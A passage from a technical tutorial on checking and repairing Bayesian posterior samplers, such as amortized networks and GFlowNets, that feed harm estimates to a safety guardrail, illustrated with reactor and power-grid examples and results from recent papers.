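| Spare capacity, faulty relay | 0.625 to 0.375 | 1 to 0 | 0.375 |
| Weak neighbour, faulty relay | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 to 0 | 0.6 |

The average is 0.325, close to the true distance of 0.3 over all three hypotheses. Da Silva and colleagues prove that, if every set of the chosen size has some chance of being selected, the average is zero only if the network is exact. On two benchmark tasks, generating sets and generating sequences, the average had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with the true distance and took as little as a thousandth of the time to compute.

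Because of this proviso, the test can fail to detect a missed mode. In practice, da Silva and colleagues take the sets from batches of hypotheses generated by a fixed policy. If that policy is the trained network or one that generates similar hypotheses, the relay practically never gets into a set, and the test covers only the first row of the table. An auditor should therefore take some of the hypotheses from other sources, such as the prior, an older Markov chain method or incident reports. The paper's statistical guarantee does not solve this problem. It includes the network's largest error on any set of the chosen size, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses, so for a large model class it guarantees almost nothing unless the network is already nearly exact.

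More familiar measures of progress, such as the training loss, are worse guides. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss can look fully converged while whole modes are missing, because training rarely visits them. The best of the three training schemes the paper compared on a genetic design task found only 39% of the 1,024 known optima.

da Silva and colleagues examined three other measures: the number of high-scoring objects found in training, the average score of the best 100, and an "accuracy" that divides the average score of the network's draws by the average under the exact distribution and caps the result at 100%. Two types of network that provably learn the wrong distribution found more high-scoring objects than a sound baseline, and their accuracy was 100% on every task. The baseline's was between 81% and 97%. The power-grid example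 shows how this can happen. Exact draws have an average score of 0.456. A sampler that misses the relay generates the high-scoring spare capacity more often, so its average is 0.497 and its accuracy is 100%.

When a network fails these tests, more training may not help, because some networks cannot represent the target. da Silva and colleagues built small graphs in which two different next steps look identical to a standard graph network. One outcome should have come up 10% of the time and the other 90%, but the network gave each 50% throughout training. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in a simple sampler on a line of 17 positions, where it missed the most probable regions entirely. Both cases were small enough to calculate the exact answer. A team can run the same check on a reduced version of its own problem,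 such as the exploding bandit's 1,024 strings, before it trusts the same architecture on a problem too large to check.

### When the prior omits the truth

All these tests measure inference error, so a sampler can pass every one of them even when the true hypothesis is outside the model class. Suppose the reactor's designers left the contaminant out of the model. Every simulated record then comes from a stable reaction or an ageing pump, and an exact sampler recovers the two in the right proportions. The histogram is flat, the coverage is correct and the distance between the network's probabilities and the scores is zero, but the harm estimate is still 0.02 instead of 0.90. Talts and colleagues state that their test cannot establish whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

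Calibration around the observed data uses real observations only to choose where to simulate, so an exact sampler passes that test as well. An amortized sampler may fail it, because networks tend to be less accurate on data unlike their training data. If a network passes on simulations from the prior but fails around the real data, there is reason to suspect the model class, although the network may just be inaccurate in that region. To find out which, the engineers have to test the model's own predictions against the reactor's records.

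## Testing the model class against real data

To find out whether the prior omits the truth, engineers have to check whether the reactor's real records resemble any data the model class produces. They also have to distinguish a poor model class from a faulty sampler, because an inaccurate sampler can make a good model class look wrong.

### The predictive check

In a *predictive check*, engineers draw hypotheses from the posterior, simulate a new dataset from each one and see whether the real data look typical of the simulated data. They usually compare one feature at a time. Suppose that 3 of the reactor's 20 runs had pressure spikes, and that the stable reaction and the ageing pump both predict a spike in 3% of runs. If the contaminant is outside the prior, the chance of at least three spikes is

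$$1 - P(0) - P(1) - P(2) = 1 - 0.544 - 0.336 - 0.099 \approx 0.02.$$

Only about one simulated record in fifty has that many spikes, so something is probably missing.

But the check also gives 2% if the contaminant is in the prior and the sampler misses it. Suppose the contaminant predicts a spike in 26% of runs. Under the exact posterior, which gives the contaminant a weight of 0.24, the chance of three or more spikes is about 24%, which is not unusual. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a failed check can mean either inaccurate inference or a simulator that cannot generate the observed data. It still counts the predictive check among the few diagnostics that are sensitive to a wrong simulator.

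*Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) calls predictive checks "mixed tests" for this reason. It also classes data censoring as a mixed test. In data censoring, analysts delete part of the data and see whether the posterior changes as an expert would expect.

A pass is weak evidence too, because it depends on the feature. The average pressure over the twenty runs might look perfectly normal.

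### Comparing real and simulated data without the posterior

Engineers can compare real data with simulations without using the sampler's draws. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* describes a way to do this with the *summary network* that many amortized samplers already have. This network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, which a second network uses to generate hypotheses. The researchers added a term to the training objective that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets toward a standard bell-shaped distribution. The summaries of real data unlike the simulations then tend to fall outside that distribution.

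They measure the gap with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,r)].$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are summaries of simulated datasets, $r$ and $r'$ are summaries of real ones, and $k$ is a similarity score that is high for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. The MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Engineers calculate the MMD for many fresh batches of simulated data, each as large as the real batch, and set the alarm threshold at the value that only 5% of these MMDs exceed.

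The researchers tried the test on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. They simulated epidemics from three versions of the model, each missing one component. Given a single time series, the test detected the version without interventions 99.8% of the time, the one without an observation component 79% of the time and the one without a "carrier" stage of infection 63% of the time. Given five series, it detected all three almost every time. The real German data from 1 March to 21 April 2020 passed, and the researchers concluded that their model was well specified for that period. That conclusion seems too strong, because the real epidemic was a single series and the test had missed 37% of the single series simulated without a carrier stage. Reactors and power grids usually have only one record each as well.

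The summaries can also omit the feature that would reveal a mismatch. In a task with two unknown means, two numbers are enough to work out the posterior. A network with two-number summaries failed to detect when the researchers changed the spread of the data or mixed in a different kind of noise. A network with four-number summaries detected both changes, but its posteriors were less accurate on the altered data. In the reactor example, if the average pressure is enough to tell a stable reaction from an ageing pump, the summary may omit the spikes, and the test will then miss them. The test can also miss small deviations: *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses a similar test and reports false negatives when the contamination of the data is too slight to reach the threshold.

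The test can raise an alarm even when the true hypothesis is in the model class. It compares the real data with simulations from the whole prior, and if the true hypothesis has a tiny prior, hardly any of those simulations come from it. If someone can name the hypothesis, the membership test will show whether it is in the class.

Engineers can name a missing hypothesis more easily if they know which features of the data don't fit. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, calculate a separate probability of misfit for each feature. They assume that every observed feature equals a simulated one plus an error. With probability one half, the error is tiny, about a hundredth of the feature's normal variation. Otherwise it comes from a wide distribution that allows very large values. They then use a Markov chain method to estimate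 the probability that each feature needs the wide error. This step uses a model of the simulated data, not the network that generates hypotheses, so a fault in that network cannot affect the result.

Ward and colleagues simulated an epidemic and moved 5% of each weekend's cases to the following Monday. The method identified the correlation between one day's infections and the next as the feature that did not fit, which would give an epidemiologist good reason to look at how cases are reported from day to day. In another example, they spread noise evenly over all ten features, and the method found little evidence either way. Sometimes a model can match either of two features but not both, and then nobody can tell which is wrong.

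### How a wrong model class makes the sampler worse

A wrong model class can make an amortized sampler less accurate, as in the experiment with two Gaussian means, because the network has to extrapolate to data unlike its simulations. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes this as out-of-distribution prediction, a well-known weakness of deep learning. Given the same data, a Markov chain method eventually settles on the hypothesis closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, which is wrong but has a clear meaning.

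Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, give a simple example. Their model describes 100 measurements that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and a neural network infers the mean from only the measurements' average and standard deviation. They added noise to the data that raised the standard deviation to about 2.2, whereas in simulations from the model it almost always lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This mild model error produced a very large inference error. Two common kinds of network gave posteriors that did not overlap at all, while the exact posterior would have stayed close to the average measurement, because in this model the standard deviation carries no information about the mean.

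Cannon and colleagues then ran a benchmark on three models for which exact methods are available. They drew 50 datasets from each and applied simple distortions at four increasing levels, such as adding a spell of high volatility to a financial time series. Three kinds of network became more erratic and generally more overconfident as the distortion grew, and changes to their architecture made no qualitative difference. Averaging several networks helped in most settings but did not prevent every failure. An older method, which keeps the 1% of simulations closest to the data, performed well on two of the models but was overconfident on the financial one.

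They point out that this inaccuracy rarely shows up when the test data are simulated from the model itself. A network can therefore pass simulation-based calibration and still fail on the reactor's records.

Disagreement between networks is a warning sign that takes little compute to check. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) compares networks trained on the same simulations that performed about equally well in validation. These networks should give similar posteriors for data like the training data. If their posteriors for the real observation differ widely, the observation is probably unlike the training data. Agreement is less informative, because all the networks may have missed the same mode.

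A network can also be inaccurate on the real data even when the model class is fine. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, note that a prior can generate extreme simulations that make it harder for the network to learn the posterior for the data of interest. They give more weight in training to simulations near the real observation. Limited computing power creates a similar difficulty. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* notes that more accurate simulators tend to be slower. A more realistic model may therefore reduce model error but increase inference error, because the team can generate fewer training examples.

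### Rerunning the same model with a slower sampler

Engineers can separate the two errors on the real data by replacing the sampler while keeping the model and the data unchanged. *Detecting Model Misspecification* does this for a model of how quickly people choose between two options. The researchers simulated 100 datasets without contamination and 100 for each of three kinds of contamination, in which 10% of the responses were fast guesses, slow lapses of attention or a mixture of the two. They ran the amortized sampler and Stan, a widely used program for Markov chain sampling, and measured the distance between the two posteriors.

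| Data | Median distance between the network's posterior and Stan's | Distance between the data's summaries and the simulated ones |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

Both samplers used the same wrong model, so the middle column contains only inference error. This error increases with the summary distance, which suggests that the summary test can also indicate sampler faults. The relationship is weaker in another of the paper's experiments, where a network learned to infer handwriting styles from the digits 0 to 4. In one version, the nines had the largest summary distance of all the unseen digits but the smallest error.

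For the reactor, a slow run that raises the harm estimate from 0.02 to 0.23 would show that the network had missed the contaminant. If the estimate stays at 0.02, the network is probably not at fault, and any large remaining error comes from the model. The slow run can't completely rule out a network error, because Markov chain methods can also get stuck in one mode. Engineers should therefore start separate runs from several hypotheses, including any that the data tests suggested.

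Reweighting the network's draws takes less computation than a full rerun. Weighting each draw by its importance weight corrects the proportions as long as the draws cover the posterior. A diagnostic called Pareto $\hat{k}$ measures how much a few very large weights dominate the rest. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) compares a network with Markov chain sampling on data from individual participants in an experiment. Reweighting could correct the network's slight error for participant B, but for participants A and G the network was too far from the exact posterior for reweighting to work, as a high $\hat{k}$ indicated.

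*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) combines these methods. It starts with the amortized draws for each dataset, uses importance weighting if the diagnostics look bad, and runs a Markov chain only if weighting is not enough. This saves a lot of computation, but a guardrail should not stop at importance weighting just because the weights are even, since the power-grid sampler also had even weights when it missed the faulty relay.

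### Training the sampler on real data

Engineers can also use the real data to prevent the sampler from failing on them. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, start from a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

$$P(D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{P(h \mid D)}.$$

The left side does not depend on $h$, so the ratio on the right must be the same for every hypothesis. If we replace $P(h \mid D)$ with the network's probability, the ratio varies wherever the network is wrong. The *self-consistency loss* penalizes the variance of the ratio's logarithm. We can calculate this loss without knowing the true explanation of a dataset, so the network can train on real records alongside simulated ones.

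Mishra and colleagues prove that, with a known likelihood, a penalty of this kind is smallest only when the network matches the exact posterior of the specified model, even if that model is wrong. The method therefore reduces the inference error from unfamiliar data but does not change the model error.

Adding real-style observations to the training data can greatly reduce a network's error. In a test with ten unknown means, a standard network trained on 1,024 simulated examples centred on 0 failed completely on data centred on 2. A network that also trained on 32 real-style observations around 3, without the true means, stayed almost exact well beyond that point. Even four such observations brought a clear improvement.

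Mishra and colleagues also modelled air passenger traffic from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019, using Stan as the reference. For the parameter that links one year's change to the next, the network's average distance from Stan's posterior was 0.161 when the network trained only on simulated data. The distance fell to 0.070 when the network also trained on data from four of the countries, and to 0.054 with eight. It was 0.009 with all 15, but in that case the network had trained on every dataset in the test.

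The choice of hypotheses used to compute the variance is important for a harm estimator. Mishra and colleagues draw them from the current network, which works well for correcting the shape of a posterior but can fail to detect a mode the network has missed. In the power-grid example, the ratio is 0.84 for both spare capacity and the weak neighbour, so the penalty is zero if the faulty relay is never sampled. Drawing some hypotheses from the prior, which they mention as an alternative, would give the relay a chance of being sampled.

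The proof also needs a likelihood that engineers can calculate. If a second network learns the likelihood, the sampler and the learned likelihood can be consistent with each other but both wrong. For instance, the loss is zero if the sampler returns the prior and the learned likelihood is the same for every hypothesis. Mishra and colleagues therefore combine the loss with ordinary training on simulations, but they still found larger errors than with a known likelihood.

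This kind of training can remove one warning that the model is wrong, which is disagreement between networks on the real data. Once several networks all reproduce the exact posterior of a wrong model, they no longer disagree. A team that uses the method should therefore keep a separate test of the model against the data.

### Reading the two tests together

In the table below, the sampler test combines the simulation checks with a reference run on the real data. The data test compares real and simulated records without using the amortized sampler's draws.

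| Sampler test | Data test | Diagnosis | Next step | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Neither test has found a fault | Look for rivals that fit the same records but predict harm | "The harm estimate is correct" |
| Passes | Fails | The truth is probably outside the class or has a very low prior | Find the features that don't fit, name a candidate and score it | "The sampler is accurate, so the estimate is safe to use" |
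| Fails | Passes | The sampler has missed a mode or has the wrong weights | Repair the sampler and recalculate the estimate | "The prior needs more hypotheses" |
| Fails | Fails | Both are faulty, or the wrong class has pushed the network outside its training data | Use the reference draws for now, and work on the model class first | "The network just needs more training" |

When the sampler passes its checks but the model fails the data test, collecting more of the same data may not help. Jewson notes that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally do not correct a wrong likelihood. More data do help if the true hypothesis was in the class but had a low prior. If nobody can name a better hypothesis, the team can change how the posterior uses the data by tempering or replacing the likelihood.

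When both tests fail, the order of repairs matters because changing the model class means retraining the sampler. The engineers can repeat the predictive check with draws from the reference run. If the chance of three or more spikes rises from 2% to 24%, the spikes are no longer evidence against the model class, and the sampler caused the original failure on that feature. If the chance stays at 2%, the model class needs work regardless of how well the sampler performs.

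### Rivals that agree on every past observation

Data tests cannot detect a missing hypothesis that makes the same predictions as an existing one for everything on record. One such pair came up in the reactor case: under $h_1$ the reaction is stable at every temperature, and under $h_2$ it runs away above the old limit. For any data $D$ from runs below the limit, the two likelihoods are equal, so

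$$\frac{P(h_2 \mid D)}{P(h_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(h_2)}{P(h_1)}.$$

Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the only hypotheses, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and that they give harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90 at the higher temperature. The harm estimate is about 0.10, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 rejects the action. If the designers leave out $h_2$, its weight goes to $h_1$ and the estimate falls to 0.01. The predicted records for low-temperature runs are identical in both cases, and so are the results of the predictive check and the summary test.

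A sampler that misses $h_2$ is easier to catch, as long as $h_2$ is in the prior, because simulation-based calibration can start from it.

If $h_2$ is outside the prior, someone has to think of it. Engineers can then do what Jewson describes as a sensitivity analysis, changing the model slightly to see how much the conclusions change. Adding $h_2$ moves the estimate from 0.01 to 0.10, across the threshold, so the decision depends on a prior weight that the records cannot test. Heating a small sample above the old limit in a sealed test vessel would provide the first observation that can distinguish the two hypotheses.

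## Repairing a sampler that never generates a supported hypothesis

If the true hypothesis scores well but the sampler never generates it, engineers have to change how they train the sampler. Most known remedies come from research on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, and can't be understood without knowing how these networks learn.

### How a generative flow network learns the right proportions

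For the power grid, a GFlowNet might start from an empty hypothesis and choose protective equipment as the type of explanation, then the neighbouring line, the relay on that line, a wrong setting for the relay, and the load at which the relay disconnects. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every permitted next choice and samples one accordingly. The finished hypotheses should appear in proportion to their scores, which are again the prior times the likelihood.

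Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a training objective that is now in wide use. For a building sequence $\tau$ that ends in the hypothesis $h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \left(\log \frac{Z\,p_F(\tau)}{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)\,p_B(\tau \mid h)}\right)^2.$$

Here $p_F(\tau)$ is the probability of building hypothesis $h$ by the sequence $\tau$, $p_B(\tau \mid h)$ is the probability of taking it apart by the same steps in reverse, and $Z$ is the network's learned estimate of the sum of all scores. The loss includes $p_B$ because several sequences can lead to one hypothesis. If two sequences lead to the faulty relay and each has a $p_B$ of one half, each gets half of the relay's score of 0.36 and should produce 15% of the draws.

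Suppose the loss is zero for every sequence. Then $Z\,p_F(\tau)$ equals the score times $p_B(\tau \mid h)$. Adding up all the sequences that end in $h$ gives

$$Z\,Q(h) = P(h)\,P(D \mid h),$$

because the backward probabilities sum to one. Adding up all the hypotheses then shows that $Z$ is the denominator of Bayes' rule, so $Q(h)$ is exactly the posterior.

### Why the loss can look converged

The proof requires zero loss on every sequence, but training measures the loss only on sequences in the training data, which the network generates itself by default. In the power-grid example, suppose that one sequence leads to each hypothesis and that the network gives the faulty relay a probability of one in a million. Its learned $Z$ is 0.84, the sum of the scores of the two hypotheses it has generated.

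| Hypothesis | Actual score | Share of draws | Implied score | Loss | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 0.60 | 71.4% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak neighbour | 0.24 | 28.6% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty relay | 0.36 | 0.0001% | 0.00000084 | 168 | 0.00017 |

The loss on the relay is very large, but as *Boosted GFlowNets* shows, it affects training only in proportion to how often the network visits the relay. A random batch of 1,024 draws will almost always have zero loss. The learned $Z$ is 0.36 too low, but nobody can tell without knowing the sum of all scores.

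A hypothesis can be this rare even if no single step is very improbable. If each of the five choices that lead to the relay has a 10% probability, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000, and a batch of 1,024 draws has about a 1% chance of containing it. At 1% per choice, the probability of the sequence falls to one in ten billion. In the largest experiments of Younis and colleagues, 64 networks together generated about 262 million objects, and even that many draws would have less than a 3% chance of including the relay. Bigger batches are a poor remedy because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps.

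### Losses that tolerate missed modes and losses that punish them

Whitammer and colleagues prove that training on the network's own draws with trajectory balance is equivalent to minimizing the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over those draws. The *forward* divergence averages over the target posterior. For a sampler that misses the relay, the reverse divergence is 0.36 whether the sampler's probability of drawing the relay is one in a million or one in a trillion. The forward divergence rises from 3.5 to 7.7, and it would be infinite if that probability were zero.

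Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Squared Error*, prove that engineers can switch from one divergence to another by changing how the loss penalizes $t$, the logarithm of the ratio of the actual score to the implied score. Squaring $t$ corresponds to the reverse divergence, and $e^t - t - 1$, which they call Linex(1), corresponds to the forward one. *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) develops a similar family of losses that also works on draws from other sources.

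Hu and colleagues tested the losses on strings of 120 bits with 60 hidden targets, counting a target as found when the network generated a string within 30 bits of it. Networks trained with trajectory balance found all 60 targets in one of five runs with the squared loss and in all five with Linex(1). However, among runs that had not collapsed onto a few targets, the rank correlation between the network's probabilities and the correct ones was lower with Linex(1) (0.74) than with the squared loss (0.81). A guardrail's designers should usually accept a lower correlation in order to find more hypotheses, because importance weights can correct the proportions of the hypotheses a sampler generates but cannot supply the ones it misses.

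However, Linex(1) penalizes a missed mode only if the mode appears in the training data. For the relay, $e^t$ is about 430,000, which roughly offsets the one-in-a-million chance of drawing it, so the relay adds about 0.43 to the average loss however rare it becomes. But all of that loss comes from rare draws. With batches of 1,024, the relay would appear in about one batch in a thousand, and the sudden huge loss could destabilize training. Even with a better loss, training still needs a way to reach the hypothesis.

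### Training on hypotheses from other sources

The easiest repair is possible when someone has already named the missing hypothesis, for instance in a membership test. Engineers can take the faulty-relay hypothesis apart at random, step by step, and add the resulting sequences to the training data. If these sequences make up 1% of each batch, the hypothesis's contribution to the average loss rises from 0.00017 to about 1.7.

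This works because trajectory balance has the same solution whatever the source of the sequences, as long as they cover all possibilities. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that methods that minimize the reverse divergence directly have to reweight draws from another source, which usually makes the training signal very noisy. In the experiments of *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022), trajectory balance trained on outside draws did better than either method trained on its own draws whenever exploration mattered.

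If nobody has named the hypothesis, engineers can make the network take some steps at random. For continuous quantities, such as the load at which the relay disconnects, *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) describes adding a constant to the variance of each step. Random steps are easy to add but seldom reach distant hypotheses. If the network chooses among ten options at each step and makes 10% of its choices at random, every option has a probability of at least 1%, so a hypothesis that takes five steps is guaranteed a probability of only one in ten billion.

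*Boosted GFlowNets* measured the effect of noise on a grid of 31 by 31 cells, where the network had 30 moves to reach high-scoring regions. On a target shaped like two rings, even a noise level of 0.5 reduced a single network's error by only about 6%. On a target with eight clusters, noise reduced the error by over 40% at the best setting, but it made little or no improvement on one with two crescents. An engineer would not know in advance which of these targets the posterior resembles.

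*Replay* stores earlier draws and trains the network on them again, so that it does not forget hypotheses it has already generated. Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, tried it on a target with 40 separate clusters. In two dimensions, choosing the stored draws by importance weight reduced the distance between the network's draws and exact ones from 607 to 6.5. In 50 dimensions, with a sampler that could also use the slope of the score, all four replay schemes they tried increased the distance, the best of them from about 3,900 to 4,300. One likely reason is that replay can store only what has already been drawn, and early draws hit most of the clusters in two dimensions but few of them in 50.

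Local search starts from a good hypothesis instead of an empty one. The program undoes the last few steps, rebuilds the hypothesis differently and keeps the new version if it scores well. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) lists local search among the current exploration methods for GFlowNets, along with replay and separately trained "teacher" networks. If the faulty relay hypothesis shares its first three choices with one the network already generates, only two unlikely choices remain. If each has a 10% chance, the search needs about 100 attempts on average instead of 100,000. For continuous parameters, Monte Carlo refinement similarly moves a draw in small random steps toward higher scores. Neither method works well if the intermediate hypotheses fit the data badly, because the search keeps rejecting them.

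### A second network for the neglected hypotheses

*Avoid What You Know* proposes Adaptive Complementary Exploration, in which a second network searches for hypotheses that the main network neglects. A hypothesis counts as neglected if its score implied by the main network is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of its actual score. The second network learns to generate only neglected hypotheses, in proportion to their scores or a power of their scores. The main network then trains on draws from both networks.

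In the power-grid example with $\alpha$ at 0.2, only the relay is neglected, since its implied score is far below 0.072. A perfectly trained second network would therefore generate only the relay. The method weights the two sets of draws by the networks' learned totals, here 0.84 and 0.36, so the relay would receive 30% of the training weight. Once the relay's implied score passes 0.072, the second network must stop generating it. By then the relay makes up about 8% of the main network's own draws, which is enough for ordinary training to correct the remaining error. The paper proves that with $\alpha$ at or below 1, when both networks reach their optimum, the main network matches the posterior exactly and the second network's total is zero.

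Earlier methods also trained a second network, but rewarded it for reaching places that looked unfamiliar or where the main network's loss was high. According to the paper, this wastes draws on regions the main network already fits well. In a search through about 10<sup>13</sup> candidate antimicrobial peptides (short protein fragments that kill microbes), the new method found roughly ten times as many distinct peptides with a predicted activity of at least 95% as its competitors did.

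The second network also has trouble exploring, because it too learns from its own draws plus some random steps. The paper shows that if both networks have collapsed onto the same hypotheses, training pushes the second one to put more probability outside that set. But this push does not indicate which of the many hypotheses outside the set has a high score, so an isolated relay hypothesis could remain undiscovered for a long time.

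### Boosting with one network after another

*Boosted GFlowNets* freezes the first network once it has stopped improving and trains a second on the *residual*, which is the actual score minus the score implied by the frozen network. For the power grid, the residual is 0.36 for the relay and zero for spare capacity and the weak neighbour, so the second network gets no reward for generating those two easy hypotheses. Each draw uses one network, chosen in proportion to its learned total. This is the first network 70% of the time and the second 30%, and the resulting mixture is the exact posterior.

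With no random noise and the same total number of training rounds, one added network reduced the error by about 85% on the two-ring target and about 80% on the crescents. On the eight clusters, one added network reduced the error by only 11% and two reduced it by 28%, so most of the error remained after boosting.

The paper also used boosting to search for antimicrobial peptides. It tested two forms of the loss, one in which the new network fits the residual directly and one in which the scores implied by the old and new networks must add up to the actual score. The table gives the average number of distinct high-scoring peptides over five runs.

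| Noise level in training | Single network | One added network, residual loss | One added network, additive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 2,672 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 70,363 | 113,658 | 72,602 |
| 0.2 | 14,872 | 59,537 | 6,067 |
| 0.3 | 4,958 | 59,787 | 163 |

Boosting found substantially more peptides in all conditions only with the residual loss, although the paper concludes this about boosting in general. With the additive loss and more noise, the boosted pair found fewer than the single network. Results also varied widely between runs. At a noise level of 0.1, the single network's standard deviation was about 105,000, larger than its average, so a team that trained one network once could have found far more or far fewer peptides than average.

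The residual loss is undefined wherever the frozen network overestimates a score, so engineers have to adjust it there to keep the target positive. Each added network also slows training, because the residual depends on all the earlier ones. A new network must still reach the relay at least once to learn that any score remains there.

### Populations that divide the hypotheses

Training many networks at once helps only if they miss different hypotheses. If each of 64 networks had a 90% chance of missing the relay, the chance that all of them missed it would be about 0.1% if their failures were independent, but still 90% if they all failed for the same reason. Younis and colleagues note that networks trained on the same scores can settle on the same modes even when they start from different random values.

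*Mixture of GFlowNets* pushes the networks to specialize in different hypotheses. A classifier estimates the probability that each network generated a given hypothesis, and the method uses these probabilities to divide the hypothesis's score among the networks. If the classifier assigns the relay hypothesis 90% to one network and 10% to another, their targets for it are 0.324 and 0.036. Because the parts always add up to the full score, mixing the networks in proportion to their learned totals gives the exact posterior if each network fits its own target. In a stronger version, when one network generates a hypothesis that belongs mainly to another, the other network trains on it.

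On the wheat genome design task, which has 1,024 known optima, the stronger version found 39% of the optima with 64 networks. With the same total number of draws, 64 independent networks found 31%, and 64 machines training one shared network found 20%. Without the exchange of hypotheses, dividing the scores did no better than independent training. Replay made little difference. Removing it reduced the coverage of both versions of the method and of the independent networks by 5% to 7%.

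The mixture can also sample modes in the right proportions. When four networks were trained on a grid with 1,024 equally good modes, each network alone was far from the target, but the KL divergence between their mixture and the target was only 0.00015. That grid was smaller than those in the main comparisons, so the result is stronger evidence that the mixing rule works than that the networks can find rare modes.

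Larger populations did not help on a landscape with a few tiny, widely separated peaks, because it was hard to reach any peak at all. A dangerous hypothesis unlike all the others may well be such a peak. Only one method found every peak on that landscape, and it did so with populations of up to eight. It randomly altered the weights of most of its networks and passed their best finds to a single learner. Its performance fell quickly in larger populations, partly because the learner then got fewer updates from the same number of draws.

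### Combining the network with sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* builds many hypotheses in parallel. After each step it weights the unfinished hypotheses by how promising they are, copies those with high weights and discards those with low ones. Choi and colleagues use the network to propose the steps and learn a second function to weight the unfinished hypotheses. The finished hypotheses are used to train the network, which should propose better steps in the next round.

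They tested this with and without their importance-weighted replay. The table gives the distance between the trained network's draws and exact draws, so lower values are better.

| Target | Network's own draws | With replay | With sequential Monte Carlo | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clusters, 2 dimensions | 607 | 6.5 | 40 | 6.5 |
| 40 clusters, 5 dimensions | 3,110 | 2,814 | 331 | 83 |
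| Robot control, 10 dimensions | 1.72 | 1.27 | 64 | 0.39 |
| Mixture of heavy-tailed clusters, 50 dimensions | 2,128 | 2,505 | 2,417 | 2,018 |

The gain is largest on the 40 clusters in five dimensions, where replay alone achieved little. Sequential Monte Carlo without replay was unstable. Its standard deviation across runs was over 100 on the robot task, and training broke down on a 50-dimensional version of the 40 clusters. Using both methods improved the result on the last target by only 5%. The first two rows are probably the better guide for a harm estimator with hypotheses made of discrete pieces, because the sampler in those tests could query the score but not its slope. Choi and colleagues leave applying this to Bayesian posteriors over statistical model parameters for future work.

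The procedure can copy a promising unfinished hypothesis only if some network draw has produced it. It can also discard the right one too early. For example, "something is wrong with the protective equipment" may explain the voltage dips no better than its rivals until the relay and its setting are specified, and the procedure may have discarded every copy by then.

### When more exploration is not enough

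Sometimes no sequence of permitted steps leads to the hypothesis. For example, the scoring program may accept a wrong relay setting even though the GFlowNet has no step that changes a relay's setting. Taking the hypothesis apart by hand quickly reveals the missing step, which can then be added.

In other cases the network receives the right training data but cannot represent the right probabilities, as happened on the line of 17 positions. In *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, da Silva and colleagues propose giving the network a memory of how it reached its current state. In a small graph where two next steps looked identical to an ordinary network, the version with memory distinguished them and learned every probability split tested, from 10–90 to 90–10.

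An engineer can distinguish this fault from poor exploration by adding many copies of the missing hypothesis to the training data. If the loss on that hypothesis remains high after long training, the network may be too limited or the optimizer may be at fault. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (Raykov and Veiga, 2026) addresses the optimizer. Raykov and Veiga keep the same source of training data but scale each update by how much it changes the probabilities of whole building sequences. This improved convergence in some of their tests, including one on learning causal graphs from real measurements of signalling proteins. They present it as a complement to the exploration methods, since hypotheses with negligible probability still contribute little to training.

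### The harm estimate after a repair

After a successful repair, the power-grid sampler gives the target posterior's harm estimate of 18.9% instead of 1.3%, and the guardrail keeps the line on.

If the designers had left relay settings out of the prior, the relay's score would be zero, so a second network would have nothing to find and a boosted one would train on a residual of zero. A team that repairs its sampler and confirms the result on hypotheses from outside the network's own draws has good evidence that the sampler matches its target, but the repair doesn't correct any errors in the target.

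## Tempering the posterior when the model class is wrong

When the model class is wrong and nobody knows which hypothesis to add, statisticians can use *tempering*, which keeps the class unchanged but gives the data less weight. They use it because, when every hypothesis is wrong, Bayes' rule can assign far too much probability to one of them, sometimes one that is not the best available.

### Where a misspecified posterior settles

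Under certain regularity conditions, a misspecified posterior concentrates on the KL-closest hypothesis. Jewson credits this result to several papers, including Berk (1966) and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012). The 2012 paper also describes how widely the posterior spreads around that hypothesis, and this width is generally wrong.

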